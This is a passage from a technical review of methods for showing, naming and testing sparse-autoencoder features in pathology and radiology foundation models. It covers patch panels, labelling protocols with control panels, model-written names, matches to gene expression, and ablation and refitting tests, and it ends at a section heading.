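A missing cap on images per scan can also distort a numerical score. Wesp and colleagues scored the coherence of a feature's top ten images by how much the organs in them overlap, then compared the result with the average for random sets of ten. Pathology studies could usefully copy this comparison. But the score, as defined, has no such cap, and the dataset averages almost 500 images per scan. Ten neighbouring slices from one patient would show nearly the same organs and easily score higher than a random set, whatever the feature responds to. The same cap should therefore apply to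 the top images and the random sets. It would also be better to compare a feature with the upper end of the random scores, because many random sets score above the average.

The surrounding tissue helps a pathologist recognise a structure, but it may not have been part of the foundation model's input. Without the outline in step 4, a viewer who sees a large gland around the patch could assume that the feature responds to the gland.

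The results of Witte and colleagues show why the panel should include activation values. They sorted the spots from each scanner separately, and the features with the largest weights for telling the scanners apart often responded to similar or even identical tissue in both sets. Readers would not guess from these pictures alone that the features identify the scanner. A separate plot showed that the weights closely followed the difference in activation between the two scans. If the panel showed 0.8 next to a spot and 0.3 next to the other scan of the same tissue (both numbers are invented), readers could see the scanner's effect at once.

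### Four patches that supply 18% of the activation

Even a careful panel of top patches can miss most of the activation that a mean-pooled classifier receives from a feature. Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches, and a feature has activation 5 on four of them, 0.1 on 900, and zero on the other 96. The four strongest patches contribute 4 × 5 = 20 units and the 900 weak ones contribute 900 × 0.1 = 90, so a panel of the top four shows the source of 20 out of 110 units, or 18%. Those four patches might contain dense clusters of lymphocytes, while the 900 share only a slight purple tint.

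The general formula follows from the definition of mean pooling. With $P$ patches, the amount that feature $j$ adds to the logit is

$$w_j\,\bar h_j = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{w_j\,h_{pj}}{P},$$

so each patch adds $w_j h_{pj}/P$. The weight and the number of patches cancel when we divide by the total, and a set $S$ of patches has the share

$$\phi_S = \frac{\sum_{p\in S} h_{pj}}{\sum_{p=1}^{P} h_{pj}}.$$

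If the panel draws on many patients, the number of patches per patient no longer cancels. A patch from patient $i$, who has $P_i$ patches, adds $w_j h_{pj}/P_i$. A patch from a small biopsy with 500 patches therefore counts 40 times as much as an equally active patch from a slide with 20,000, but sorting by activation ranks them equally.

To judge how well a panel of nine top patches represents the rest, we can measure the share of total activation that comes from all patches at least as active as the weakest one in the panel. If that share is 70%, the panel samples the range where most of the activation comes from, whereas at 5% it shows a rare extreme. This measure is more useful than the share from the nine patches alone, which is always tiny in a large cohort.

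These shares describe the total activation, whereas a patient's contribution is usually measured from the cohort average. The weak activations may not matter if every patient has them. To find out, we can divide the activation range into bands, such as weak and strong. Let $m_b$ be the part of the patient's pooled value that comes from band $b$, and $\mu_b$ the cohort average of that part. The contribution is then

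$$w_j(\bar h_j - \mu_j) = w_j\sum_b (m_b - \mu_b).$$

In the next table, the patient from the example belongs to one of two invented cohorts. The feature's average pooled value is 0.10 in both.

| | From weak patches | From strong patches | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Average in cohort 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average in cohort 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

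The patient's contribution is $0.01\,w_j$ in both cases. In cohort 1, all of it comes from the strong patches, so the top four are the right pictures to show. In cohort 2, the patient has as much strong activation as anyone else, so the contribution comes entirely from the weak patches. The top four would not help explain why this patient's score differs from the average.

A similar calculation works for the whole model. Band $b$'s share of the feature's variance across patients is $\mathrm{Cov}(m_b, \bar h_j)/\mathrm{Var}(\bar h_j)$, and the shares of all bands add up to 1. A weak background that is the same in every patient has a share of zero, even if it supplies 82% of the activation. Builders who report this share for the range their panel covers can show whether the top patches represent the differences that the classifier uses.

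### How much people learn from top examples

Top examples help people understand a unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Inception V1, a network trained on everyday photographs. For one unit at a time, participants saw nine images that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then had to decide which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The examples were real photographs in some trials and synthetic images in others. A program makes the synthetic images by adjusting the pixels until the activation is extremely high or low.

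The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with real photographs and answered correctly almost four seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 91% with real photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Experience with such networks made no significant difference.

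The second experiment also varied the number and kind of examples. With a single strongly activating photograph, accuracy was only 73%. Showing nine photographs instead of one tended to help, as did adding weakly activating ones. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important for their decisions. This is a good reason to include such images in a clinical panel, which usually shows only the images that activate a feature most.

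However, Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible to measure people's best possible performance. The two photographs in each trial came from opposite ends of the activation range. In the invented slide, this is like telling a patch with activation 5 from one with zero. The experiment doesn't show whether people could tell 0.1 from zero, and patches at 0.1 supply most of that slide's pooled value. Participants also knew the objects in the photographs from daily life, while reading tissue takes training.

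Pathologists seem to find real images easier to read than synthetic ones too. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on embeddings from the pathology foundation model UNI and generated images that maximised its output for each of nine tissue classes found in bowel cancer slides. Four pathologists assigned real and generated images to the classes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), fell from 0.75 for real patches to 0.31 for generated images.

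Gustav and colleagues made other images by averaging the activations of similar patches at an intermediate layer and generating an image to match each average. Pathologists' agreement on these images of typical activations was 0.58, higher than on images of extremes, though the two methods also differ in other ways. The study examined whole classes rather than sparse features, and agreement among pathologists doesn't prove that they understood the model correctly.

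A more basic weakness of synthetic images is that they may not explain how a network processes real photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that in ordinary networks, synthetic images pass largely through different units than natural images do. They also show that someone can build a network whose top synthetic images misrepresent what a unit responds to. Finally, they prove that such images can guarantee a correct understanding only if one already knows a lot about the network, so there is no such guarantee for a black box.

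Retrieved patches are safer because they are real inputs. They guarantee that the feature had the printed activations on these patches and that no other eligible patch in the collection had a higher one. But they don't show how the feature behaves over the rest of its range. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if two units that behave differently can have the same visualisation, and top patches can fail this test as well. Suppose a second feature also has activation 5 on the four strongest patches of the invented slide but zero on the other 996. The two features have identical panels, but the pooled value is 0.11 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

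### Sampling across the activation range

A panel can distinguish these two features if it also includes weaker activations. It is better to draw each active patch with probability proportional to what it adds to the pooled value, which is the activation $h_{pj}$ for a single slide and $h_{pj}/P_i$ for a cohort. Drawing active patches uniformly at random would not work well, because on the invented slide only about one panel in 25 would contain any of the four strongest patches.

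The nine-patch panel for the invented slide would then contain, on average, between one and two strong patches and between seven and eight weak ones. To avoid an unlucky draw, the builders can sort the patches by activation, cut the list into nine segments with equal total contributions, and draw one patch from each. The caps per patient and site still apply, although they make the proportions slightly less exact.

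Viewers may see nothing that the weak patches have in common. This hardly matters if the weak band accounts for little of the feature's variance across patients, and the builders can then show more of the strong patches instead. But if the weak band accounts for most of the variance, nobody has a description of what the classifier mainly uses the feature for, and the builders should state this in the explanation even if the top patches look clear.

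In their experiments, Borowski and colleagues took the weakly activating photographs from the lowest end of the activation range. A sparse feature usually has no distinct low end, because it is zero on most patches, but a few zero-activation patches chosen at random are still worth showing. If several of them contain the pattern that viewers saw in the top patches, the description is too broad, because the feature is often inactive when that pattern is present.

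But many random patches will show fat or plain connective tissue, which reveals little about where the boundary lies. Near misses are more informative. Their embeddings are close to those of the top patches, but the feature has little or no activation on them. If the top patches all show lymphocytes on darkly stained slides and the near misses show equally dense lymphocytes on paler slides, the feature probably depends on the stain as well as the cells. With a TopK SAE, the builders should check the value before the cutoff, since the cutoff may have caused a zero activation.

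Kim and colleagues also argue that many clinically important patterns are easier to understand by comparison, and add generated images in which one feature increases step by step. Near misses provide a comparison with real tissue.

A panel of 24 images could combine all of these:

| Images | Selection | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 top patches | Highest activation, with caps | What activates the feature most |
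| 10 sampled patches | Probability proportional to contribution | Whether the same pattern appears where most of the activation comes from |
| 6 near misses | Little or no activation, embedding close to a top patch | What the feature requires beyond the obvious pattern |
| 4 zero-activation patches | Random | Whether the pattern is also common where the feature is inactive |

The builders should label the groups and print every activation, so nobody mistakes a near miss for a typical example. Pathologists can then judge the panels, as they did for *Histoscope*, an open-source tool for inspecting sparse features.

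The numbers in the table are only a suggestion, and the argument for sampling rests mainly on the arithmetic of pooling. A small change to the experiment by Borowski and colleagues could test whether sampling helps people. One group of pathologists would see 24 top patches and another would see the mixed panel, and both groups would choose which of two new patches activates the feature more. The pairs should include some with similar activations, such as 0.1 and zero, which the team proposes as a next step.

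## Naming what the patches have in common

Once a panel is ready, someone has to name it, for example "lymphocytes" or "cribriform glands". People who quote the explanation later will mostly repeat the name without the pictures, so a wrong name can do more damage than a badly chosen patch.

Pathologists can agree on the wrong name for a feature. Suppose that in a collection of a million patches, 50,000 show dense lymphocytes. A feature is active on 10,000 patches, all of which show dense lymphocytes on darkly stained slides. Every patch in the feature's panel will show dense lymphocytes, so any two pathologists will probably agree to name it "dense lymphocytes". Yet the feature is inactive on four out of five patches that fit that name.

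Raters who agree that a panel looks coherent are judging only the patches in it, and almost any direction in embedding space yields a coherent set. A name also implies which other patches will activate the feature. A labelling protocol should therefore end with someone using the name to predict the activations of new patches, so that the builders can count the mistakes.

### A labelling protocol

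For a list of 20 features, the protocol could work as follows:

1. Divide the patients in the image collection into a naming set and a test set before anyone looks at the pictures.
2. Make one panel per feature from the naming set. Add ten panels of random patches and ten panels of matched tissue, and shuffle all 40. To make a matched panel, replace each patch of a real panel with a random patch of the same tissue type from the same hospital.
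3. Show the panels to at least two pathologists. Hide the weights, the outcomes and the fact that a given panel is a control.
4. Each pathologist works alone and writes a short name, what a patch must show to fit it, and what would rule a patch out. "Nothing in common" is a valid answer.
5. Save these answers. Only then let the pathologists discuss the panels and settle on one name per feature.
6. Give each name, without its panel, to a pathologist who has seen none of the panels. Show this rater 60 patches from the test set, half of which activate the feature, and ask which ones do.
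7. Repeat step 6 with the names swapped between features.

Step 3 hides the weights because pathologists who know that a feature has a large positive weight for relapse may look for signs of aggressive disease in its panel. The random panels show how often pathologists find a pattern where there is none, and the matched panels show how often tissue type alone makes a panel look coherent. If the pathologists find a common pattern in eight of the ten matched panels, finding one in 17 of the 20 feature panels is little evidence that the features capture anything beyond tissue type.

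The result of step 6 depends heavily on which inactive patches the rater sees. In the lymphocyte example, the rater would correctly mark all 30 active patches. If the 30 inactive patches come at random from the whole collection, only about 4% show dense lymphocytes, so the rater would score about 98% even though the name fits five times as many patches as it should. If the inactive patches all show dense lymphocytes on paler slides, the rater would mark them all as active and score 50%, the same as guessing. Half of the inactive patches should therefore be near misses, and the builders should report the score on them separately.

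As in the mixed panel, the active patches should come from the whole activation range, in proportion to what they contribute to the pooled value. With 60 independent patches and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a good name from a useless one but not to rank two good ones. If a name fails, the builders should keep the feature on the list, but they can leave it unnamed and show its images.

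Swapping the names in step 7 tests whether they are specific. If "lymphocytes" predicts another feature's activations just as well as that feature's own name does, the two names don't distinguish the features, even if both are accurate.

### Two pathologists who seldom said no

*Histoscope* tested feature panels on two blinded pathologists. It trained a TopK SAE on the foundation model UNI's embeddings of SPIDER, a dataset of colorectal tissue patches. The SAE is unusually large: its download page, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, lists 49,152 features, with 250 active on each patch.

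The tool ranks features by how well each one singles out the patches of one diagnostic class, using the area under the precision–recall curve. This area is high if patches of that class fill the top of the feature's activation ranking. The tool also labels features as monosemantic or polysemantic. The pathologists judged 82% of the panels monosemantic. They confirmed all 50 of the tool's monosemantic labels but rejected 32 of its 38 polysemantic labels, judging those features monosemantic too. Most of those 32 captured a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnostic classes. A feature for mucus, for example, might respond only to mucus and still be active in more than one class. Class labels are therefore a poor way to decide whether a feature is monosemantic.

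The abstract doesn't give the total number of panels. The 88 features it mentions had 82 positive verdicts, or 93%, which doesn't match the overall 82%. The figures would fit a total of 100 panels if the pathologists rejected the other 12, but this is a guess. The abstract also gives no figure for agreement between the two pathologists and mentions no control panels, and the released files don't include the pathologists' responses.

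Without controls, the 50 out of 50 is hard to interpret. It does show that these raters accept such panels very often, since a true acceptance rate of 93% would produce 50 acceptances in a row less than 3% of the time. But how strongly an acceptance supports the claim that a feature is monosemantic depends on how often the raters would accept a panel unrelated to a feature. An acceptance multiplies the odds of monosemanticity by at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 if they accept 80% of matched-tissue panels, and by up to ten if they accept only 10%.

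All six features that the pathologists rejected were among the 38 that the tool had labelled polysemantic. If they had rejected six of the 88 at random, the probability of this would be about 0.5%, so their verdicts depended on the pictures. However, a feature that singles out one diagnostic class has a panel drawn mostly from that class, and such patches tend to look alike anyway. Random patches from the same class would be the right control. A second useful test would be to ask the pathologists to name the pattern in each panel and check those names on new patches, since they can call a panel monosemantic without committing to a particular pattern.

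### Names written by a model

Pathologists can't realistically name 49,152 features, so some teams use a model to write the names. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) did this for chest radiographs in *MedSAE*. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on embeddings from MedCLIP, a network that links radiographs to their written reports. For each feature, they gave the medical vision–language model MedGemma the 15 images with the highest activation and 15 from the middle of the ranking, then asked it what concept the images shared. The prompt allowed non-medical answers, such as an artefact or the patient's position.

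The team then gave MedGemma each name with 30 random images that activated the feature and 30 that didn't, and measured how accurately it identified the images that matched. This is a version of step 6, with a model as the rater. For 21 different names, accuracy was at least about 70%. The best name, which combined severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air and air under the skin, reached 82%. Only two entries of the original MedCLIP embedding did as well. Accuracy dropped when the team shuffled the names between features, so the names carried some information about their own features.

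The SAE's 21 successes against the embedding's two are less impressive than they look, because an SAE with thousands of features has more chances to produce a good match. About 30% of the features were dead, which leaves roughly 5,700. If the team tested all of these, 0.37% succeeded, compared with 0.39% of the 512 embedding entries. The SAE's true share is probably higher, since the team removed duplicate names before counting, and the team's plots of the accuracy distributions also favour the SAE. A rater who guessed on 60 images would reach 70% accuracy about once in 750 attempts, so around eight of 5,700 features could pass by luck. Retesting the successful names on fresh images would eliminate most of these lucky passes.

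Several of the names are also hard to tell apart. Nine of the 21 mention pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), and two features are named "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema". Because the inactive images were random, a name that mentions any severe illness may have been enough to separate many of the active images from the rest. Testing each name on near misses, such as radiographs with oedema that don't activate the feature, would show whether its details are accurate.

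Using the same model to write and test the names adds another risk. If MedGemma regularly mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, it may write the wrong name and then make the same mistake on the test images, so the wrong name will score well. A second model or a radiologist should do the testing. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to validate the names, and warn that the names are sensitive to the choice of top images.

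Another way to check a name is to compare it with an independent written reference. Lazard and colleagues compare automatic explanations of slide classifiers with reference descriptions that pathologists curated for seven tasks. This can show whether an explanation recovers known morphology, but it can't confirm a name for a pattern missing from the reference.

### Names that come from annotations

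Zafeiriou and colleagues named 69 of their 2,048 features without asking anyone to interpret a panel. They used 812 tissue microarray spots on which groups of three pathologists had outlined nine kinds of tumour structure. They took an SAE they had already trained on biopsies and trained it further, adding the task of predicting from the sparse features what fraction of the three pathologists had marked each structure at each location. Each feature had an adjustable gate for each structure, and a penalty on open gates kept the number of features per structure small. They named a feature after a structure if its gate for that structure ended above 0.5.

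Three of the nine structures were too rare to model reliably, so six names remained. The training adapts the features to the names, which means that a good fit on the 812 spots would prove little. The team therefore used 203 other spots to test the fit of single features. For each feature and structure, it computed the lift,

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\sum_t h_t v_t \big/ \sum_t h_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t v_t},$$

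where $h_t$ is the activation at location $t$, $v_t$ is the fraction of pathologists who marked the structure there, and $T$ is the number of locations. A lift of 3 means that the structure is three times as common where the feature is active, weighted by activation, as it is overall. A feature fits its name if no other structure has a higher lift.

The AUROCs in the table measure how well the summed features of each set locate the structure. The team repeated the training for these scores so that each set was tested only against outlines by pathologists who had not contributed to its training.

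| Structure | Features in the set | Features that fit their name | AUROC | AUROC over seven training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 20 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 10 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 |
| Cords of tumour cells | 15 | 14 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 |
| Solid groups of tumour cells | 12 | 3 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 |
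| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside the tumour) | 5 | 1 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 |

A feature can be in more than one set, so the table contains 89 assignments, of which 64 fit. A name can work for a set but fail for its members, as with the solid groups. Their summed activation identifies solid tumour very well, but only three of the 12 features fit that name best, because the set shares most of its features with the cords. A panel for one of these features under the heading "solid groups" would usually be mislabelled.

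Three of the seven training runs started from independently trained SAEs. Except for comedonecrosis, the AUROCs changed by less than 0.01, even though SAEs trained with different seeds usually learn different features. Names that come from annotations may therefore still apply after retraining with a new seed, since the annotations guide each new SAE towards the same structures.

How well the names transfer depends on which patches are compared. The AUROC of 0.849 for cribriform glands at another hospital includes easy cases, such as patches without tumour. When the team used only patches with Gleason pattern 4, the grade to which cribriform glands belong, the AUROC was 0.789, with a 95% interval from 0.629 to 0.963. The non-cribriform patches in this set are harder to distinguish from cribriform glands, so the lower figure is the better test of the name, but the test data come from only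 21 patients. A conventional network that the team trained on the same annotations scored 0.746, and the intervals overlap widely.

The team also combined the last three sets in the table to detect pattern 5, the most aggressive grade. On 101 new spots, the AUROC was between 0.846 and 0.919, depending on which of six pathologists supplied the reference. This is a less demanding test of transfer, because 143 of the annotated spots came from the same dataset. The public dataset with scans from three scanners has grades for whole slides but no outlines of structures, so it can't be used to check whether the names still fit on the Hamamatsu scanner, where the named features made up a smaller share of the activation.

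### Good names from a network that has learned nothing

A feature can pass a naming test even if the network it comes from has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. (Korznikov and colleagues instead tested partly random SAEs on trained language models.) Another language model described each of 100 features per SAE, based on text that activated the feature. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated the feature.

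In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained versions did clearly better. The test could still detect meaningless input, because the scores fell to near chance when the team replaced the vector for each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

A random network can produce features that are easy to name because it passes on much of the structure of its input. Many features of the random models responded to one word or a handful of words, so a description like "responds to the word *the*" fits them very well. In trained models, the features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those of the random models stayed simple. The results show that high average scores don't prove that SAEs have found learned features, though Heap and colleagues emphasise that they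 don't show that SAEs on trained models fail to find them.

The experiment used text, but an image network with random weights would also pass on colour and texture. An SAE trained on such a network might well have features for dark purple patches or for pale, fibrous ones, and pathologists could name them easily and predict them accurately. Those names would be correct, but they wouldn't be evidence that the foundation model had learned any pathology. Builders who want to claim that it has should run the same SAE training and labelling protocol on a copy of the model with random weights, and compare both how specific the names are and how often they succeed.

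### Matching features to measured cells

A name has firmer support if it comes from a measurement of the tissue. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* used cell counts for this. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* uses gene expression, measured on the same sections that supplied the images. The technique, Xenium, records the position of individual RNA molecules, so the benchmark can count how many molecules of each gene lie within a patch. (The team behind Kim and colleagues' study instead had pathologists interpret selected features, and also related features to gene expression.)

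The benchmark covers 52 cell identities, which are cell types defined by marker genes, such as *MZB1*, *JCHAIN* and *SDC1* for plasma cells. To map where a cell type is likely to be, the benchmark divides each marker's count in a patch by the count expected from the patch's total RNA, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and sets negative averages to zero. It then searches 3,000 groups of features for the one that follows each map most closely.

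Correlation with the map isn't enough, because different immune cells often occupy the same tissue. Let $\rho(g,s)$ be the correlation between feature group $g$ and cell identity $s$. If the group follows only $s$ plus independent noise, its correlation with another identity $s'$ should be $\rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)$. Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with T cells, and the maps of T cells and B cells have a correlation of 0.7. We would expect 0.42 between the group and B cells. If the actual value is 0.55, the excess of 0.13 suggests that the group follows B cells in their own right. The benchmark combines such excesses into a penalty and chooses the group with the highest quality:

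$$Q = \rho(g,s) - 3\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s'}\max\big(0,\;\rho(g,s') - \rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)\big)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of other identities in the comparison. Without the penalty, the 52 identities had only 34 to 43 different best matches, depending on the foundation model, so some feature groups would have received two or more names. With it, there were 46 to 51.

### How a large dictionary finds matches by chance

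The penalty doesn't remove the risk that the best of thousands of features matches a map by luck. How strong such a chance match can be depends on the number of independent observations. The benchmark has 112,056 patches, but neighbouring patches show similar tissue, so a cell type that occurs in a few large clusters may provide no more information than 100 independent patches. For roughly normal, independent features, the expected highest correlation would then be as follows:

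| Unrelated features searched | Highest correlation expected by luck |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.34 |
| 20,480 | 0.39 |

With 100,000 independent patches, even the last of these values would be only about 0.01. So a correlation of 0.35 can be strong evidence or none at all, depending on how clustered the tissue is.

Grouping features made little difference to the benchmark's average score, which was 0.315 with grouping and 0.319 without. Without grouping, doubling the dictionary from 8 to 16 times the embedding's length raised the score only to 0.322. These small differences are reassuring for the comparison between models, but they don't rule out chance matches, because the highest correlation expected by chance rises slowly as features are added to a search that already covers thousands.

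The natural-image networks in the benchmark provide better evidence on whether the pathology models' matches are due to luck. They had the same number of feature groups and were tested on the same tissue, so they had a similar chance of lucky matches. For the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, their best groups reached correlations of only 0.06 to 0.12, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 for the pathology models. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pathology models' matches for these cells. Overall, the natural-image networks scored 0.214 to 0.232 and the pathology models 0.299 to 0.371.

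For T cells, natural-image networks reached 0.52 to 0.65, and the pathology models were only 0.04 higher on average. For B cells, there was no difference. These cells are small, dark and often densely packed, so a network never trained on tissue can apparently track them by texture. A match with T-cell genes therefore doesn't show that a feature distinguishes T cells from other small, dark cells. These results seem at odds with the earlier PathAI study, in which a natural-image network yielded no features that tracked cell counts, though the two studies used different networks and measurements.

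Builders can measure the chance level by shifting the gene map across the section, so that it keeps its clusters but no longer lines up with the tissue. They then repeat the search over all features and record the best quality score. They do this for 1,000 random shifts, and a name is credible if the real match scores higher than at least 95% of the shifted ones, with a stricter limit if they test many names. They should also choose the match on some patients and confirm it on others. In the benchmark, 25 of the 52 identities had clear hotspots on fewer than two sections, so they couldn't be tested on a second one.

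Even a confirmed match supports only a modest name. On the 27 identities that did have such hotspots, the matched groups had average correlations of 0.21 to 0.37 with the gene maps, compared with 0.33 to 0.54 for conventional models trained to predict the maps from the full embeddings. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the map's variance, though some of the remaining variance is measurement noise. Each patch is 120 micrometres wide and contains many cells, so a feature may respond to the tissue in which T cells gather rather than to the T cells themselves. "More active in patches with T-cell RNA" is therefore a safer label than "T cells".

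## Testing whether a feature drives the prediction

An accurate name doesn't show that the classifier's predictions depend on the feature. In a linear classifier on sparse features, ablating feature $j$ by setting it to zero just subtracts $w_j\bar h_j$ from a patient's logit. Setting it to its cohort average instead changes the logit by the feature's contribution. A chart of ablation effects therefore repeats the ranking by contribution and can't confirm it.

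Counting flipped predictions has the same limitation, although it looks more like independent evidence. If the threshold is a logit of zero, removing a feature that adds 0.4 to the logit flips the prediction for a patient whose logit is 0.3 but not for one whose logit is 3. The number of flips depends partly on how many patients have logits near the threshold.

Ablating a feature is informative when the classifier is non-linear, because the effect then depends on the other features. For a linear classifier, builders can learn more by refitting the model without the feature, comparing the feature with others that are equally active, or changing the image and rerunning the whole pipeline.

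### Refitting without the feature

Ablation keeps all other weights fixed. Refitting lets them adjust, so it shows whether the remaining features carry the same information. For a linear regression without a penalty, removing feature $j$ and refitting increases the unexplained variance by

$$w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar h_j)\,(1-R_j^2),$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. If a lymphocyte feature's weight times SD is 0.6, the increase is 0.36 when no other feature is related to it, but only 0.018 when the others predict 95% of its variance. Logistic regression behaves similarly, though the formula is no longer exact.

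Builders can report the AUROC on held-out patients for the full, ablated and refitted models.

| AUROC after ablation | AUROC after refitting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The feature does little to rank patients |
| Falls | Recovers | The model uses the feature, but other features can replace it |
| Falls | Stays low | The feature carries information that the others lack, or it cancels noise in them |

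If the SAE has split lymphocytes into two features, the refitted model can recover its performance, as in the second row, by shifting the weight from one to the other. It may still depend on lymphocytes, so builders should also refit without the whole group of lymphocyte features. Witte and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large scale when they masked scanner features while training their relapse classifier.

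Refitting without a feature also produces a different model. The refit can show that the data contain a substitute for the feature, but the model in clinical use still relies on the original feature. Small differences in AUROC may be due to chance, so builders should compare them with the differences they get by refitting on bootstrap samples with the feature included.

### Comparing with equally active features

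Removing features may damage a prediction simply because it removes a lot of activation. To isolate the effect of a particular set, builders can compare removing it with removing random sets of equal size and activity. In a linear classifier, this comparison tests whether the features have unusually large weights for how active they are. In a non-linear one, it also shows how much removing features damages predictions in general.

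Zafeiriou and colleagues ran this comparison on their prostate grading network. They removed the named features for each Gleason pattern and counted how many locations on 100 slides the network still assigned to that pattern.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in calls | Change with 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
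| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The named features matter more than the random ones, but the team matched the random sets on how often their features are active, not on how strongly. Since the named features supply about 40% of the activation on tumour tissue, removing a random set may have taken away much less of the network's input. With only 20 random sets, the p-value also can't go below 1/21, or just under 0.05.

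*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of language models, used a stricter control that also matched average strength. In one task, removing nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random features reduced it to 93.6% on average. Pathology studies could adopt this control with little extra work.

When Zafeiriou and colleagues removed every feature named for pattern 4, about half of the pattern 4 calls remained. They conclude that some of the evidence lies in unnamed features. Removing the features for well-formed glands raised pattern 4 calls by 52%. The network may treat well-formed glands as evidence against higher patterns, as the team suggests. But the edited input may also match no real gland, because it keeps everything about a well-formed gland except the features for its shape. The network wasn't trained on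 such input, so its response may be weak evidence of how it grades real tissue.

### Five features and 1,000 tumour calls

In their June 2026 preprint, Kim and colleagues used ablation to audit several pathology classifiers with their method, PICASSO. Its SAE was trained on Virchow2 embeddings of over 120 million patches from 32 cancer types. It has 40,960 features, of which exactly 30 are active on each patch.

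The first audit concerned a classifier that detects breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. It learns an attention weight for each patch, averages the transformed patch embeddings with those weights, and predicts from the average. Because the classifier is non-linear, the team ranked the features by Integrated Gradients. This method raises all features together from zero to their actual values, averages the slope of the output with respect to one feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's activation. (In a linear classifier, the slope is always the weight, so the result would be $w_j h_j$ again.)

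The team then took 1,000 samples that the classifier had classified as tumour and removed the features in order of importance. Removing the top five changed the classification to normal in over 80% of the samples. This shows that the top-ranked features have a large effect on these classifications, which isn't guaranteed in a non-linear model.

It is less clear that the classifier as a whole relies on five features. The dataset has only 400 slides, so the 1,000 samples are probably patches, and a slide with many tumour patches might keep its label after the same edit. It is also unclear whether the features were ranked once for all samples or separately for each. If each patch had its own top five, many different features could have been removed across the samples.

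The team compared this result with removing features in random order, but how useful that control is depends on which features they drew from. If they drew from all 40,960, five random features would include an active one on only about one patch in 270, so the control would usually remove nothing. A fairer test would draw from the 30 active features and match them by strength.

All the flips also went from tumour to normal. The classifier may label a patch normal when every feature is set to zero, in which case removing enough features of any kind will eventually produce a normal prediction. It would help to run the opposite experiment by keeping the top five features, removing the other 25 and checking whether the classifier still predicts tumour.

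### A classifier that learned tissue folds

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut and tried to remove it. To find features that respond to tissue folds, they first trained a sparse logistic regression on 1,000 patches with artefacts and 1,000 clean ones. They inspected the features with nonzero weights, generated images to see what each one changed, and kept five. In a check on 100 patches, suppressing only the two dominant features removed the folds from over 80% of the generated images.

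They then trained a tumour classifier on data in which tissue folds occurred with normal tissue, and tested it on data in which the folds occurred with tumours. The figures are averages over ten splits of the data.

| Test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Validation data with the same bias as the training data | 0.990 |
| External data with the correlation reversed | 0.612 |
| The same external data after suppressing the fold features | 0.950 |

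Sensitivity is the share of tumour samples that the classifier calls tumour. Its recovery to 0.950 without retraining is good evidence that the classifier had relied on folds and that the five features captured most of the cue. Because the team had planted the shortcut, they also knew the right answer, which auditors rarely do.

But sensitivity alone can't show that suppression repaired the classifier. Suppose a classifier has the logit $0.5 + 2T - 3F$, where $T$ is 1 for tumour tissue and 0 for normal tissue, and $F$ is 1 if there is a fold and 0 otherwise.

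| | Logit | Logit with $F$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: tumour without fold | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Training data: normal with fold | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Reversed data: tumour with fold | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Reversed data: normal without fold | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the reversed data, the classifier misclassifies every sample. Setting $F$ to zero corrects its predictions for all the tumours, so sensitivity rises from 0 to 1. The normal samples have no folds to suppress, so the classifier still labels them as tumour. The AUROC would now be perfect, because every tumour scores above every normal sample, but the threshold would be too low to separate them.

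In this example, setting $F$ to its training average of 0.5 solves the problem, because the model then outputs 1.0 for tumours and −1.0 for normal tissue. Refitting without $F$ would also work, because the model would have to separate the classes by $T$. Kim and colleagues report only sensitivity for this experiment. Specificity, the share of normal samples that the classifier labels normal, would show whether their classifier had the same problem.

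### Changing the image instead of the embedding

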